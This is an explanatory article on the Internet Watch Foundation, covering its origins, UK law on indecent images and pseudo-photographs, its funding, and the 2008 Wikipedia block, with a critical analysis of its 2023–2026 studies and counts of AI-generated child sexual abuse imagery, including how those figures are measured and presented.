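# The Internet Watch Foundation and its reports on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

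## What the Internet Watch Foundation is and how it works

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images and videos of child sexual abuse on the internet, asks hosting companies to delete them, and helps other companies block whatever is still online. It is based near Cambridge, employs about 75 people and gets most of its funding from internet companies. It uses the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for images or videos of the sexual abuse of children that are criminal under the relevant law, and rejects the older phrase "child pornography" because a child cannot consent. Since 2023 it has also published the most cited counts of CSAM made with generative AI, which the UK government has drawn on for new criminal law. How reliable those counts are depends partly on who does the counting, which legal tests they apply and who funds them.

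### Origins in 1996

In August 1996 Chief Inspector Stephen French of the Metropolitan Police sent an open letter to Britain's Internet Service Providers Association. He enclosed a list of 132 newsgroups, public discussion boards that providers carried on their own servers, and asked the providers to drop them. The first groups on the list had names that made their purpose clear, but further down the list also included groups for adult erotica. The police believed that a provider carrying such material was its publisher and was breaking the law. French hoped that self-regulation would spare the police the need "to move to an enforcement policy".

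Parliament had not debated any of this. Ian Taylor, the science and industry minister, also warned that unless providers embraced "responsible self-regulation", there would be calls for legislation to regulate the whole internet. One provider, Demon Internet, called the police request "unacceptable censorship", which annoyed the trade body's chairman. Over the summer and autumn, the police let it be known that they planned to raid a provider and bring a test case.

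Peter Dawe, the founder of the early commercial provider Pipex, proposed a solution. His charitable trust had formed the Safety Net Foundation, and the Department of Trade and Industry helped to arrange talks between the foundation, the providers, the police and the Home Office. In September 1996 the foundation reached an agreement with the trade body and with LINX, the London exchange where providers connect their networks. Providers agreed to help the foundation identify the sources of illegal content and to make their users easier to trace. The foundation was soon renamed the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Despite its protests, Demon became a driving force behind the IWF, and a Demon employee chaired the first funding board. After consultants reviewed the IWF for the government in 1999, it relaunched with an independent chairman, partly to answer the charge that it favoured the providers.

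The IWF is voluntary in that no statute created it and no law obliges a company to join, but the companies that set it up did so under threat of prosecution. It stopped handling reports of incitement to racial hatred in 2011 and of criminally obscene adult material in 2017, and now deals only with sexual imagery of children.

### The law that analysts apply

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, make or share an indecent photograph of a child, defined as anyone under 18. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 also makes it a crime to possess one. No statute defines "indecent". The government guidance *Criminal investigations indecent and obscene material* says investigators must apply the standard of ordinary right-thinking members of the public. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, advises that the photographer's motive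 and the circumstances of the shot are irrelevant, because the photograph itself must be indecent.

The same offences cover pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. AI-generated CSAM, which includes altered pictures of real children as well as wholly synthetic ones, is therefore as illegal in the UK as a photograph if it looks like one. A drawing or an obviously artificial picture may instead be a prohibited image, the legal term for a non-photographic sexual image of a child, which falls under a separate and lesser offence in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The IWF pursues photographs and pseudo-photographs anywhere in the world but non-photographic images only on UK servers, and it used the same distinction to sort the AI images in its forum studies.

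Analysts also grade indecent images by severity, using the Sentencing Council's guideline for judges, according to the IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content*. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers all other indecent images. The grade is based on an image's content, not its origin, so a synthetic image can be Category A.

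Looking at this material is legally risky because English courts treat opening an image on a computer as "making" it. Section 46 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* created an exception for people who need to make such images to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A memorandum of understanding between the Crown Prosecution Service and the National Police Chiefs' Council explains how the exception works and is meant to protect people whose legitimate duties expose them to the images. It recognises the IWF, alongside the police, as an authority to which they can report. The exception is a defence that a person can claim and the authorities can test, rather than a blanket immunity.

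### What happens to a report

A report is usually one web address. Members of the public, companies, police forces and hotlines abroad send reports in, and children in the UK can report images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. Most reports, however, come from the IWF's own searching, so the total depends in good part on how much searching it does. According to its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (IWF, 2026), the IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, of which 287,273 (64%) came from proactive detection.

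An analyst then assesses the report by hand. In 2025 analysts confirmed that 311,610 reports, about seven in ten, showed CSAM, linked to it or advertised it. The IWF calls these "actioned" reports in its statistics. One report may contain a single image or thousands, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of images. Staff record the severity of each image or video in grading software called IntelliGrade. They reviewed 1,264,393 files this way in 2024 and judged 734,048 of them criminal, according to the IWF's *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts* (2025).

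Next the IWF traces where the content is hosted. If the server is in the UK, it sends the hosting company a notice to take the material down and works with the police. It sent 163 such notices in 2025, and companies removed the material within 24 hours in 88% of cases, once within a minute. Only 951 of the 310,437 web addresses the IWF acted on that year, or 0.3%, were hosted in the UK. Bulgaria accounted for 28%, the United States for 16% and the Netherlands for 11%. For content hosted abroad, the IWF alerts the local hotline through INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, or the police where no hotline exists, but it can't control how quickly the material is then removed.

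The URL List is a confidential list of web addresses that contain CSAM. Internet companies use it to block access while removal is pending. The IWF lists individual pages, and adds a whole site only if the site exists to distribute CSAM. It updates the list twice a day and counted 260,699 criminal addresses on it for 2025, up from 100,682 in 2018. The list covers publicly available websites, while the police handle peer-to-peer exchange.

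The hash list works on files instead of addresses. A hash is a digital fingerprint computed from an image, so a platform can check each upload against the list without anyone looking at the picture. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or lightly edited copies. The IWF has recorded 3,224,085 hashes since 2015. *'Game-changer' in combating online sexual abuse of children* (Jacques, 2020) reported a 2020 agreement under which the IWF shares its hashes with companies in the United States and elsewhere through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF has also begun to offer small firms a free checking service, Image Intercept, which scanned about 12.6 million files in 2025 and found 16,339 matches, roughly one in 770.

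Hash matching recognises only images that an analyst has already assessed, so it cannot detect a wholly new AI-generated image until someone finds it, grades it and adds its hash to the list.

### Money, governance and the AI companies

The Charity Commission's *Financial history Internet Watch Foundation* shows that the IWF had an income of £7.05 million in the year to March 2025, up from £4.53 million four years earlier. Members' subscriptions brought in £4.86 million, or 69%. Nominet, the registry that runs the .uk domain, gave about £795,000, and the Home Office gave £526,000 to pay for hashing images in the government's Child Abuse Image Database. Spending rose by a sixth to £7.17 million, slightly more than income, as the trustees drew on reserves to adapt the organisation to new online safety law. The IWF's *Partnerships* lists donations for 2025/26, including £250,000 from OnlyFans,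 a subscription platform known for adult content, which paid for a new taskforce to analyse the IWF's data.

The IWF's board has eleven members: an independent chair, six other independent trustees, three trustees from industry, and one co-opted by the board, a seat meant for a human rights specialist. Every member company can nominate someone to a Funding Council, which elects the industry trustees. Catherine Brown chairs the board and received a fee of £30,000 in 2024/25; the other trustees received no pay. Kerry Smith became chief executive in August 2025, succeeding Derek Ray-Hill, who had been interim chief executive for a year after Susie Hargreaves left. Hargreaves had run the IWF since 2011.

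By the end of 2025 the IWF had 228 members. They pay between about £1,000 and more than £90,000 a year, depending on their sector and size, according to the IWF's *Fees*. The IWF publishes a list of members grouped by contribution band. AI model developers have joined recently. The IWF announced Stability AI's membership in July 2024 (IWF, 2024) and Black Forest Labs' in March 2025 (IWF, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere also joined during 2025, according to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. The IWF therefore now receives some of its funding from companies in the industry its AI reports cover.

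### The Wikipedia block of December 2008

On 4 December 2008 the IWF received a report about the English-language Wikipedia's article on a 1976 album by the rock group Scorpions. The article showed the album's original cover, a photograph of a child that had been controversial on release and that the record company had replaced in some countries. Analysts judged it a "potentially illegal indecent image" and put it at the lowest of the five levels of severity then in use. The next day the IWF added the addresses of the article and the page describing the image to its list. The FBI had looked at the same cover after a complaint that May and found no breach of American law.

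The block affected far more than two pages because of how providers applied the list. Checking the exact address of every request would be slow, so many providers first checked only which server the customer wanted. If that server held any listed page, they sent the traffic through a proxy, an intermediate machine that checked the exact address. Because one article was listed, all Wikipedia traffic from six providers, which together served about 95% of British residential users, went through a handful of proxies. Millions of people therefore appeared to share a few internet addresses. Wikipedia uses those addresses to distinguish unregistered editors and block vandals, so blocking one vandal blocked everyone behind the same proxy. For several days, people in much of Britain could not edit the encyclopedia without an account, and many with accounts had to ask for blocks to be lifted. The picture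 itself remained accessible because its file had a separate address.

On 7 December the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, protested that the IWF had blocked the text along with the picture, and said it knew of no jurisdiction that had held the image illegal. News coverage spread the album sleeve to other sites. On 9 December, after an appeal, the IWF's board took the page off the list. The board still considered the image "potentially in breach" of the 1978 Act, but had weighed "the length of time the image has existed and its wide availability". The IWF added that it would not list copies on other foreign servers, though it would act against any on a British server.

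The affair took five days from report to reversal, and critics objected most strongly that no court was involved. J. R. Raphael of *PC World* complained that a non-governmental body was acting as the "morality police" for nearly all of Britain's internet users. Frank Fisher, in *The Guardian*, attacked the IWF's secrecy, since nobody outside could tell what was on the list, and a visitor might see only a "page not found" error and never learn that the page had been blocked. In 2009, a software developer complained to the Charity Commission that the IWF served the providers who funded it and not the public.

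The IWF has answers to much of this criticism. Its spokesperson said it became a charity in 2004 to submit to stricter governance. Ken Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, carried out a human rights audit of the IWF in 2013–14 and told its members he was "deeply impressed" by the staff's commitment to free expression and privacy. Independent experts audit the hotline every two years, and INHOPE also inspects it. Companies hold only three of the eleven seats on the board. The list is kept secret because publishing it would give people a directory of CSAM.

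These replies address the quality of the analysts' work better than the remedy for their mistakes. Site owners can appeal only if they know about the block, and the IWF has faced criticism for not telling them. It advises companies to show a page explaining the block, but each company decides what its customers see. Wikipedia's editors noticed at once because the side effects were so large, but the owner of a small site abroad might not notice. The confidentiality also makes the AI figures harder to check. Viewing the images is generally a crime, so an outside researcher cannot simply regrade the IWF's sample.

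### A voluntary body beside a regulator

Persuasion does not always work, even when ministers support it. The provider Zen Internet refused to use the URL List until September 2009, citing doubts about its effectiveness. IBTimes UK reported in *Amazon and Apple Under Fire For Not Funding Online Child Porn Watchdog* that Amazon was first asked for support in August 2009 and had given no money five years later.

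The Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites and apps to protect people in the UK from illegal content, and makes Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, responsible for enforcing this. Since the first duties took effect in March 2025, services have had to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and remove such content once they know of it. By October 2025, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

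Ofcom supervises companies' systems and does not search the web for images to grade. The IWF grades images but has no power to punish anyone. In November 2025 they signed a memorandum that "lays the groundwork" for the IWF to assist the regulator (Ofcom, 2026). *Partnership between UK online safety regulator and IWF* reports that this includes helping to identify CSAM (Figueiredo, 2026). The Act has also changed the purpose of an IWF subscription. Providers first subscribed to avoid legal intervention, but a subscription can now help them comply with the law. Ofcom's codes now call on some services to check uploads against hashes of known CSAM, and the IWF built Image Intercept to help smaller firms comply.

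The IWF takes its own position in the debate over that law. Catherine Brown, its chair, wrote in the 2025 accounts that it would keep calling for Ofcom and the government "to be more ambitious". When Parliament took up measures against AI models made to produce CSAM, the safeguarding minister Jess Phillips credited the IWF and the children's charity NSPCC with having "campaigned fiercely" for them.

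## The forum studies of 2023 and 2024

The IWF's hotline began recording AI-generated CSAM in May 2023. Between 24 May and 30 June its analysts investigated 29 web addresses suspected of carrying it and confirmed that seven did. Some of the confirmed material was Category A. On 18 July the IWF (2023) asked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to treat the threat as "the top priority" when he hosted an international summit on AI that autumn.

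Susie Hargreaves, then the IWF's chief executive, acknowledged that seven addresses was a small number, saying, "We are not currently seeing these images in huge numbers." Her appeal was about what might follow. The hotline's ordinary work could not show how common the images were, because analysts searched mainly where they already knew they would find photographs of real abuse. By October they had actioned only 15 reports containing AI-generated CSAM. The IWF therefore began searching specifically for this material.

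### One forum in September 2023

For the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (October 2023), analysts chose a single CSAM forum on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through software that hides users' identities. They identified 20,254 AI-generated images posted there in September. They set aside 9,146 that either showed no child or showed one in a clearly non-criminal way, which left 11,108 "judged most likely to be criminal". The IWF gives no detailed rule for this first sort. Twelve of its analysts then assessed the 11,108 images in a combined 87.5 hours, or about 28 seconds an image.

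IWF analysts judged 2,978 images criminal, 27% of those they assessed. Of these, 2,562 (86%) were realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs, and the other 416 were prohibited (non-photographic) images.

Criminal images made up 27% of the 11,108 images the IWF assessed, but 15% of all 20,254 posted. The IWF's press release, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023), gave the 11,108 figure and left out the 20,254. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of the harms by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), applied the 27% to all of the roughly 20,000 images, which would mean about 5,500 criminal images, nearly twice the real number.

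Most of the images that analysts discarded showed children but fell short of the criminal threshold. The realistic criminal AI images on this forum were not markedly more extreme than all the CSAM the IWF had found in 2022. Of the AI images, 22% were Category A, 22% Category B and 56% Category C, compared with 20%, 26% and 54% for the 2022 material.

### The same forum six months later

The IWF reviewed the forum again for the 30 days from 9 March to 7 April 2024 and published the results that July in *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?*

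| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108, after a first sort | 12,148, all those left after removing duplicates |
| Analysts' time | 87.5 hours | 130.5 hours |
| Judged criminal | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| Category A, as a share of pseudo-photographs | 22% | 32% |
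| AI videos posted | 0 | 9 |

Users posted about a third fewer AI images than before, but the number of criminal images rose from 2,978 to 3,512, an increase of 17.9%. NBC News' *More AI-generated child sex abuse material is being posted online* (2024) put the increase at 17%. That figure may refer to pseudo-photographs alone, which rose by 16.5%, or someone may have dropped the decimal instead of rounding up to 18%.

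The two samples are only roughly comparable. In 2024 analysts removed duplicates before assessing any images. The IWF reports no such step for 2023, so that year's total may count some pictures twice, in which case the true rise was larger than 18%. But analysts never fully assessed the 9,146 images they set aside in 2023, and if any of those were criminal, the true rise was smaller. The criminal share of all images posted rose from 15% to 25%. Among assessed images it rose only from 27% to 29%, because the 2023 figure comes from a preselected batch.

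A few prolific users posted large batches in each period, and they were not entirely the same people. One or two of them could account for the extra 534 images and for some of the ten-point rise in Category A, which the IWF attributes to better technology and more practised users.

The nine videos were new to the forum, and all were deepfakes, meaning real footage altered with AI. In its press release, *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (2024), the IWF also stressed that 90% of the images were realistic enough for analysts to assess them under the same law as photographs, up from 82%. That percentage covers every image assessed, including the thousands that were not criminal. Among the criminal images, the realistic share slipped from 86% to 85%, so the study does not show that the illegal material had become more realistic by the legal test.

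### What a single forum can and cannot show

The two studies show that AI-generated CSAM exists in the thousands and that most of it is realistic enough to be treated as photographs under UK law. The wider research in both reports also found images of known victims, whom analysts recognised from earlier abuse imagery. Evidence from a single forum is enough to show that such material is not hypothetical.

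A study of one forum can't show how common the material is elsewhere. The IWF warned that this forum leaned towards less severe imagery and towards girls, who appeared in over 99% of the criminal pseudo-photographs. Thread views rose by 22% between the two periods, but without a count of individual users, it is unclear whether more people were looking or the same people were looking more often.

The hotline's ordinary reports suggested a much smaller problem. In 2023, 220 of 392,660 reports (0.06%) contained AI-generated content, criminal or not. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, recorded 4,700 such reports out of more than 36 million. These proportions may be too low, since analysts were not concentrating on AI material and may have mistaken some of it for photographs. Still, the IWF concluded in July 2024 that growth had been "gradual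 and not exponential in nature". Nine months earlier, Hargreaves had warned that the material "threatens to overwhelm the internet". The IWF explains in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* that it excludes the forum images from its yearly report totals, so adding the two together would be misleading.

### Do synthetic images harm real children?

Some of these images do not depict a real person. The IWF has argued since 2023 that they still harm real children, because offenders reuse victims' likenesses, investigators lose time, abuse comes to seem normal, and viewers become more likely to abuse a child in person. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims and weakens with each one after it.

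There is good evidence that offenders reuse the likenesses of real victims. The IWF found one offender sharing AI models made to depict 128 named victims. One of the victims its analysts recognised was a girl it calls Olivia, whose abuse had ended years before. Victoria Green, who runs the Marie Collins Foundation, a charity for victims, said that people in Olivia's position are revictimised at every viewing and that this is "no different with AI images". Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the known effects of circulating abuse imagery, such as shame and post-traumatic stress, will almost certainly persist, but say it is not yet clear whether AI versions cause a distinct kind of trauma. Neither forum study counted how many of its criminal images showed an identifiable child, so the extent of this harm is unknown.

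The claim about investigators' time is plausible, and some testimony supports it. In July 2023 Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technical officer, feared that analysts could waste time trying to find "children that do not exist". That October Ian Critchley, the national police lead for child protection, said that officers who identify victims were already feeling an effect. Yet the IWF thought there was a low risk that it would send police after a virtual child, because its analysts refer a case only when they have details such as a name or a school, which a synthetic image would normally lack.

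The burden falls more heavily on NCMEC and the police. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on 52 interviews, which Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* dates to between mid-2024 and early 2025. Mainstream platforms reported the CSAM they found without systematically checking whether it was AI-generated, which left that sorting to NCMEC and the police. Frontline platform staff also thought there was still little AI-generated CSAM on their services. Neither they nor Critchley estimated how many hours were lost or how many children were missed.

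Evidence that the images normalise abuse is thinner. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research showing that people who view CSAM tend to play down the harm rather than openly approve of abuse, and they reason that "nobody was hurt" is easier to believe of a synthetic picture. They also cite a UK survey in which 40% of adults either thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or weren't sure. But they concede that there is little evidence directly linking such beliefs to offending. Christensen and Vickery (2023), in *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders and the Harms of Offending*, observed that little is known about people who offend with virtual material.

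The IWF went furthest beyond its evidence in its claims about contact offending. In July 2023 Hargreaves said "We know there is a link" between viewing the imagery and going on to abuse children. In October she cited a survey by Protect Children, a Finnish charity, in which 37% of CSAM users said they had sought direct contact with a child online after viewing. The respondents were anonymous volunteers on the dark web, and viewing the material may not have caused them to seek contact.

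Studies of convicted and charged offenders point to a lower risk for most of them. *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation material offences* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 30 samples with 25,978 people. Over an average follow-up of about five years, official records showed a new contact offence for 0.6% of those whose only sexual offences involved images, compared with 8.8% of those who had also committed a contact offence before. A second pooled analysis, *Recidivism rates among online child sexual exploitation material offenders* (2025), found a rate of 0.66% over about four years among people with at least one conviction for such images.

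Official records miss many contact offences. In *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (2011), 12% of online offenders had a known history of contact offending, but in the six studies that asked them, 55% admitted to one. The two groups overlap, but these figures do not show which behaviour came first. The low reoffending rates do not refute the IWF either. Police had already caught these people, which may have deterred them, and there is no comparison group of similar men who never viewed CSAM. The rates also cover CSAM offending in general and do not separate out people who view only AI images. D'Urso and Giuliani (2026), in *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, reviewed 29 studies and concluded that some people do escalate, but that the research cannot establish a causal path.

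The most serious objection is that synthetic images could reduce abuse. The philosophers Moen and Sterri argued in 2018, before the current image generators existed, that material made without any real child may not be inherently harmful and might replace offending for some people. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, one of whom works for the child-safety organisation Thorn, reply that these images are not comparable to supervised drug treatment, because people use them in private and without limit. They add that researchers have found links to real CSAM in a widely used AI training dataset, so the claim that no real child was involved is often untrue. They still allow that some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, could help certain individuals avoid offending.

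This objection does not excuse altered pictures of real children, and a wholly invented image can still mislead an investigator if it looks like a photograph. The objection is strongest for obviously artificial pictures that show no real child. The case that those pictures cause harm depends on the claims that they normalise abuse and lead viewers to escalate. The evidence for these claims is poor, but the evidence that such pictures prevent abuse is no better.

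### What the IWF asked for

The 2023 report identified two gaps in the law. The Serious Crime Act 2015 bans manuals on sexually abusing children but excludes pseudo-photographs, so a guide to making AI-generated CSAM was legal. Possessing an AI model adapted to make such material was also legal. The IWF was unsure what to do about the models, because possession might count only as preparation and prosecutors would struggle to prove what a model had been trained on. It also noted that no UK court had yet decided whether offences involving wholly synthetic pseudo-photographs deserved lighter sentences.

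It made eight recommendations in October 2023 and reviewed progress on most of them the following July.

| Recommendation, October 2023 | Progress reported by the IWF, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Government should raise AI-generated CSAM at the AI summit and seek international alignment | A joint event with the Home Office; a non-binding pledge with 33 signatories |
| The Ministry of Justice should review the law and ban guides | Amendments tabled, none passed |
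| Government should consider letting the IWF examine AI training datasets | Work under way with departments |
| The College of Policing should update its training, and police graders should get clear guidance | Guidance in preparation; separate deepfake training issued |
| Regulators should oversee AI models before release | Government declined to "rush to legislate" |
| AI companies should prohibit CSAM in their terms of use | Stability AI, OpenAI and many others had done so |
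| Search engines should drop links to models associated with AI-generated CSAM | AI developers had adopted voluntary safety principles |
| Technology companies should plan for moderating AI and real CSAM mixed together | No entry |

The weakest match is on search engines, where voluntary principles for developers are a different thing from removing links.

The IWF added four recommendations in 2024, all calling on the government to legislate. It wanted the ban on manuals to cover pseudo-photographs, and a new offence of using personal data or digital information to create models or files that help people make AI-generated CSAM. It also wanted a law against chatbots that simulate sexual communication with a child, and measures to keep "nudifying" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, away from UK users. Parliament had already seen several of these ideas as amendments to bills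 that fell when the 2024 general election was called. In October 2023 the IWF had declined to say whether an offence covering models was desirable or even possible, but nine months later it was asking for one.

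## The counts of 2025 and 2026 and what they measure

Besides its forum studies, the IWF counts the AI-generated CSAM that its hotline finds in ordinary work and publishes totals once or twice a year. It has variously counted reports, files, videos alone and still images alone. Growth in 2025 was 14%, 154% or 26,385%, depending on the unit.

| What the IWF counted | Unit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
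|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criminal AI imagery | Actioned reports | 51 | 245 | – | – |
| Realistic AI imagery | Reports | – | 193 | 491 | – |
| Realistic AI images and videos | Files | – | 7,007 (implied) | 8,029 | – |
| Realistic AI videos | Files | – | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Realistic AI still images | Files | – | 6,994 (implied) | 4,586 | 6,310 |

"Realistic" imagery means imagery that UK law treats as a pseudo-photograph. The figure of 245 reports for 2024 comes from heise online's *Watchdog*, and the IWF calls it a 380% rise, from 51. Most of the 2025 figures come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, part of its annual report. That page also gives a total of 15,036 files for 2024 and 2025, from which the two implied figures for 2024 follow by subtraction.

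The 2026 figure comes from a story in The Guardian. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) and bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) both retell that story. The IWF says in its October release that it found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it gives the number for those six months as more than 6,000 in a post that Pandey reproduces.

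### Fewer still images, many more videos

The IWF announced the 8,029 files as a record in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), the press release for its March 2026 study *Harm without limits*. But compared with the previous year, still images fell by about a third, from 6,994 to 4,586, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443 and account for the whole increase.

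The rise in videos is large, but the percentage is close to meaningless with a base of 13. If analysts had found one more video in 2024, the increase would have been about 24,500% instead of 26,385%. The base was also probably too low, since the IWF's yearly report totals leave out material found on forums, such as the nine AI videos of spring 2024. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* also cites a rise of more than 550-fold in Category A videos, which implies a base of four.

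Reports rose much faster than files because the average report contained fewer files, about 16 in 2025 compared with 36 in 2024. The growth rate also depends on which months are compared. The Japan Times reported a 400% increase, from 42 webpages in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025. If those webpages belong to the same series as the yearly reports, the hotline recorded about 151 in the second half of 2024, 210 in the first half of 2025 and 281 in the second. On that basis, the biggest increase came in the second half of 2024, and the count then grew by between 30% and 40% in each half of 2025.

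The IWF's original total of 7,644 AI images for 2024 does not fit the table, as it is 650 more than the IWF's later figures imply. The most likely reason is that the original total included prohibited images, such as drawings and cartoons. That would also explain why 245 reports contained criminal AI imagery but only 193 contained realistic imagery. If so, the comparable total rose 6%, from 7,657 files in 2024 to 8,111 in 2025, of which 82 were prohibited items.

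The IWF suggests that the number of still images may have fallen because offenders switched to video as video models became more widely available. It doesn't record such switches and is relying on what its analysts have noticed. Still images rose again in 2026, which would not be expected if offenders had simply switched to video. The October figures cover only still images, so they don't show whether videos also kept rising.

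Pandey gives the 2026 increase as 40%, based on a 2025 count of 4,512 images. With the annual report's count of 4,586, the increase is 38%. The IWF often makes small corrections like this. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), published in January, gave 312,030 confirmed reports and 3,440 AI videos for 2025, which were later corrected to 311,610 and 3,443. The choice of 2025 as the baseline makes more difference than these corrections, because it was a low year for still images. The pace in early 2026 was about 2.75 times that of 2025 but only 1.8 times that of 2024.

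### Has AI imagery overwhelmed the internet?

AI material is still a small part of what the hotline handles. The 491 reports make up 0.16% of the 311,610 that analysts confirmed in 2025. The share is larger among files. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, 4,586 of 449,298 criminal still images (1%) and 3,443 of 63,682 criminal videos (5.4%) were AI-generated.

All of these shares may be somewhat too low. Confirmed reports include pages with no imagery on them, such as advertisements, manuals and links typed out as plain text, which analysts began to act on in 2025, according to the IWF's *Types of Reports*. IWF staff also graded more than 600,000 images and videos from the Home Office's police database that year. If the file totals include the criminal ones, they cover material that police collected as well as what the hotline found online.

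In October 2023, Hargreaves warned that AI imagery "threatens to overwhelm the internet". She gave no date, so the warning could still come true, but two years later AI accounted for about one in a hundred of the criminal still images the IWF recorded. Analysts may be missing some AI images, but for the true share to be even a tenth, they would have to be mistaking about nine in ten of them for photographs, and there is no evidence of error on that scale. The warning looks better supported for video, where AI's share rose from almost nothing to about one criminal video in eighteen within a year.

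The IWF's descriptions of the trend conflict. It says in the executive summary of *Harm without limits* (2026), also titled the *AI CSAM Report 2026*, that AI-generated CSAM is "a relatively small proportion of overall reports" and that volumes "continue to rise steadily". On the web page introducing the same study, it says that volume and severity have "increased exponentially". "Steadily" better describes the growth in reports. Only the video figures could support "exponentially", and two yearly figures are too few to establish exponential growth.

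*Harm without limits* consists mostly of analysts' observations and excerpts from offenders' conversations on the dark web. These are good evidence that offenders welcome each improvement in the technology, but they can't show how many offenders use it. The IWF published the study with a Savanta poll of 2,204 UK adults, 82% of whom wanted the government to regulate AI systems so that they are safe by design.

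### Severity and the share showing girls

Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos from 2025 in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF took this to show that "AI is being used to create more violent content". But Category A is broader than violence because it includes all penetrative sexual activity. Analysts also grade each video by its most severe moment, so differences in length could affect the comparison.

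The share of AI videos in Category A fell from 78% in the first half of 2025 to 57% in the second. The Japan Times reported 1,006 Category A videos out of 1,286 for the first half. Subtracting those from the full-year figures leaves 1,227 out of 2,157 for the second half.

In 2025, 23% of AI-generated still images were Category A, compared with 15% of other still images. AI images were also more likely to be in Category C, the least severe grade (64% compared with 50%). Over 2024 and 2025 together, 33% of AI still images were Category A, which implies about 40% in 2024. The still images therefore became much less severe on average, while videos became far more numerous and were mostly Category A. The IWF's claim that the material is becoming more extreme holds for the number of Category A files, which rose by roughly a fifth, but hardly at all for their share, which was about 40% of AI images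 and videos combined in each year.

The IWF's pages describe the comparison group differently. One page compares AI videos with "non-AI images" (46%) and AI images with "non-AI videos" (23%). The labels appear to be swapped, and the figures cover two years, which would explain why the 46% does not match the 43% for 2025. The executive summary of the annual report (IWF, 2026) applies the 43% to "videos involving real children". "Non-AI videos" is more accurate, because many AI videos use the likenesses of real victims.

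Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images from 2025, compared with 77% of other criminal images. Pandey gives 98% for the first half of 2026. These percentages cover only still images because the IWF does not record the sex of children in videos. They also count images rather than individual children, and the same child can appear in many images.

### Why the counts can move on their own

The IWF says that its findings "should not be interpreted as a measure of global prevalence". One reason is that the totals depend on where its analysts look. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* lists 17 analysts who search for material, respond to public reports and monitor trends. If a few of them spent a month on sites that specialise in AI videos, the yearly count could jump without any change in how many such videos exist. To tell whether a rise came from more material or more searching, an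 outsider would need to know how many hours analysts spent looking for AI material each year.

A few large finds can also greatly raise the file totals, because one web address can hold thousands of files. With only 491 reports in 2025, a handful of big collections could have supplied most of the 3,443 videos.

The totals also depend on how the IWF treats copies, variations and collages. Identical copies share a hash, so analysts need to assess the file only once, and it adds one to the count even if thousands of people share it. Changing a single pixel produces a new hash, so fifty slight variations of one picture add fifty. The IWF counts a collage as a single image, however many pictures it contains. The AI images of 2025 included 180 collages.

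Recognising AI images is the hardest problem, and it is getting harder. Analysts used to identify them by their overly polished look, but the IWF says this stopped working in 2025 because many now look like ordinary, imperfect photographs. According to the IWF, analysts often realise that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim from earlier material. They have no such clue when a realistic image shows an invented child, so they may count it as a photograph. The AI totals are therefore probably too low, by a margin that may grow each year. They probably also over-represent known victims, so even a full breakdown of the identified AI images would not reliably show how often such imagery uses a real child.

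The same uncertainty can help offenders. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which a person accused of abusing a child claims that real footage of the abuse is AI-generated.

Calls to a helpline also suggest that use is rising, and this evidence does not depend on the IWF's searching. Vicky Young, who runs the Stop It Now helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour, said in the IWF release of January 2026 that the number of callers who mentioned using AI to view or create child sexual abuse images had doubled in a year. She gave no totals, and greater awareness may have made callers more willing to mention it.

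### What children report about themselves

Since 2025, Report Remove, the service for children's own reports, has let children indicate that they believe an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026) counts 397 reports with at least some suspected fake imagery in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts found criminal imagery in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of those from 2026.

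These counts rely on children's own judgement that an image was "faked", which covers any kind of digital manipulation, including ordinary photo editing, so they do not count AI images specifically. The IWF says that analysts "confirmed" more AI or otherwise manipulated imagery in 2026, but the analysts confirmed only that the imagery was criminal and relied on the child's account for whether it was fake.

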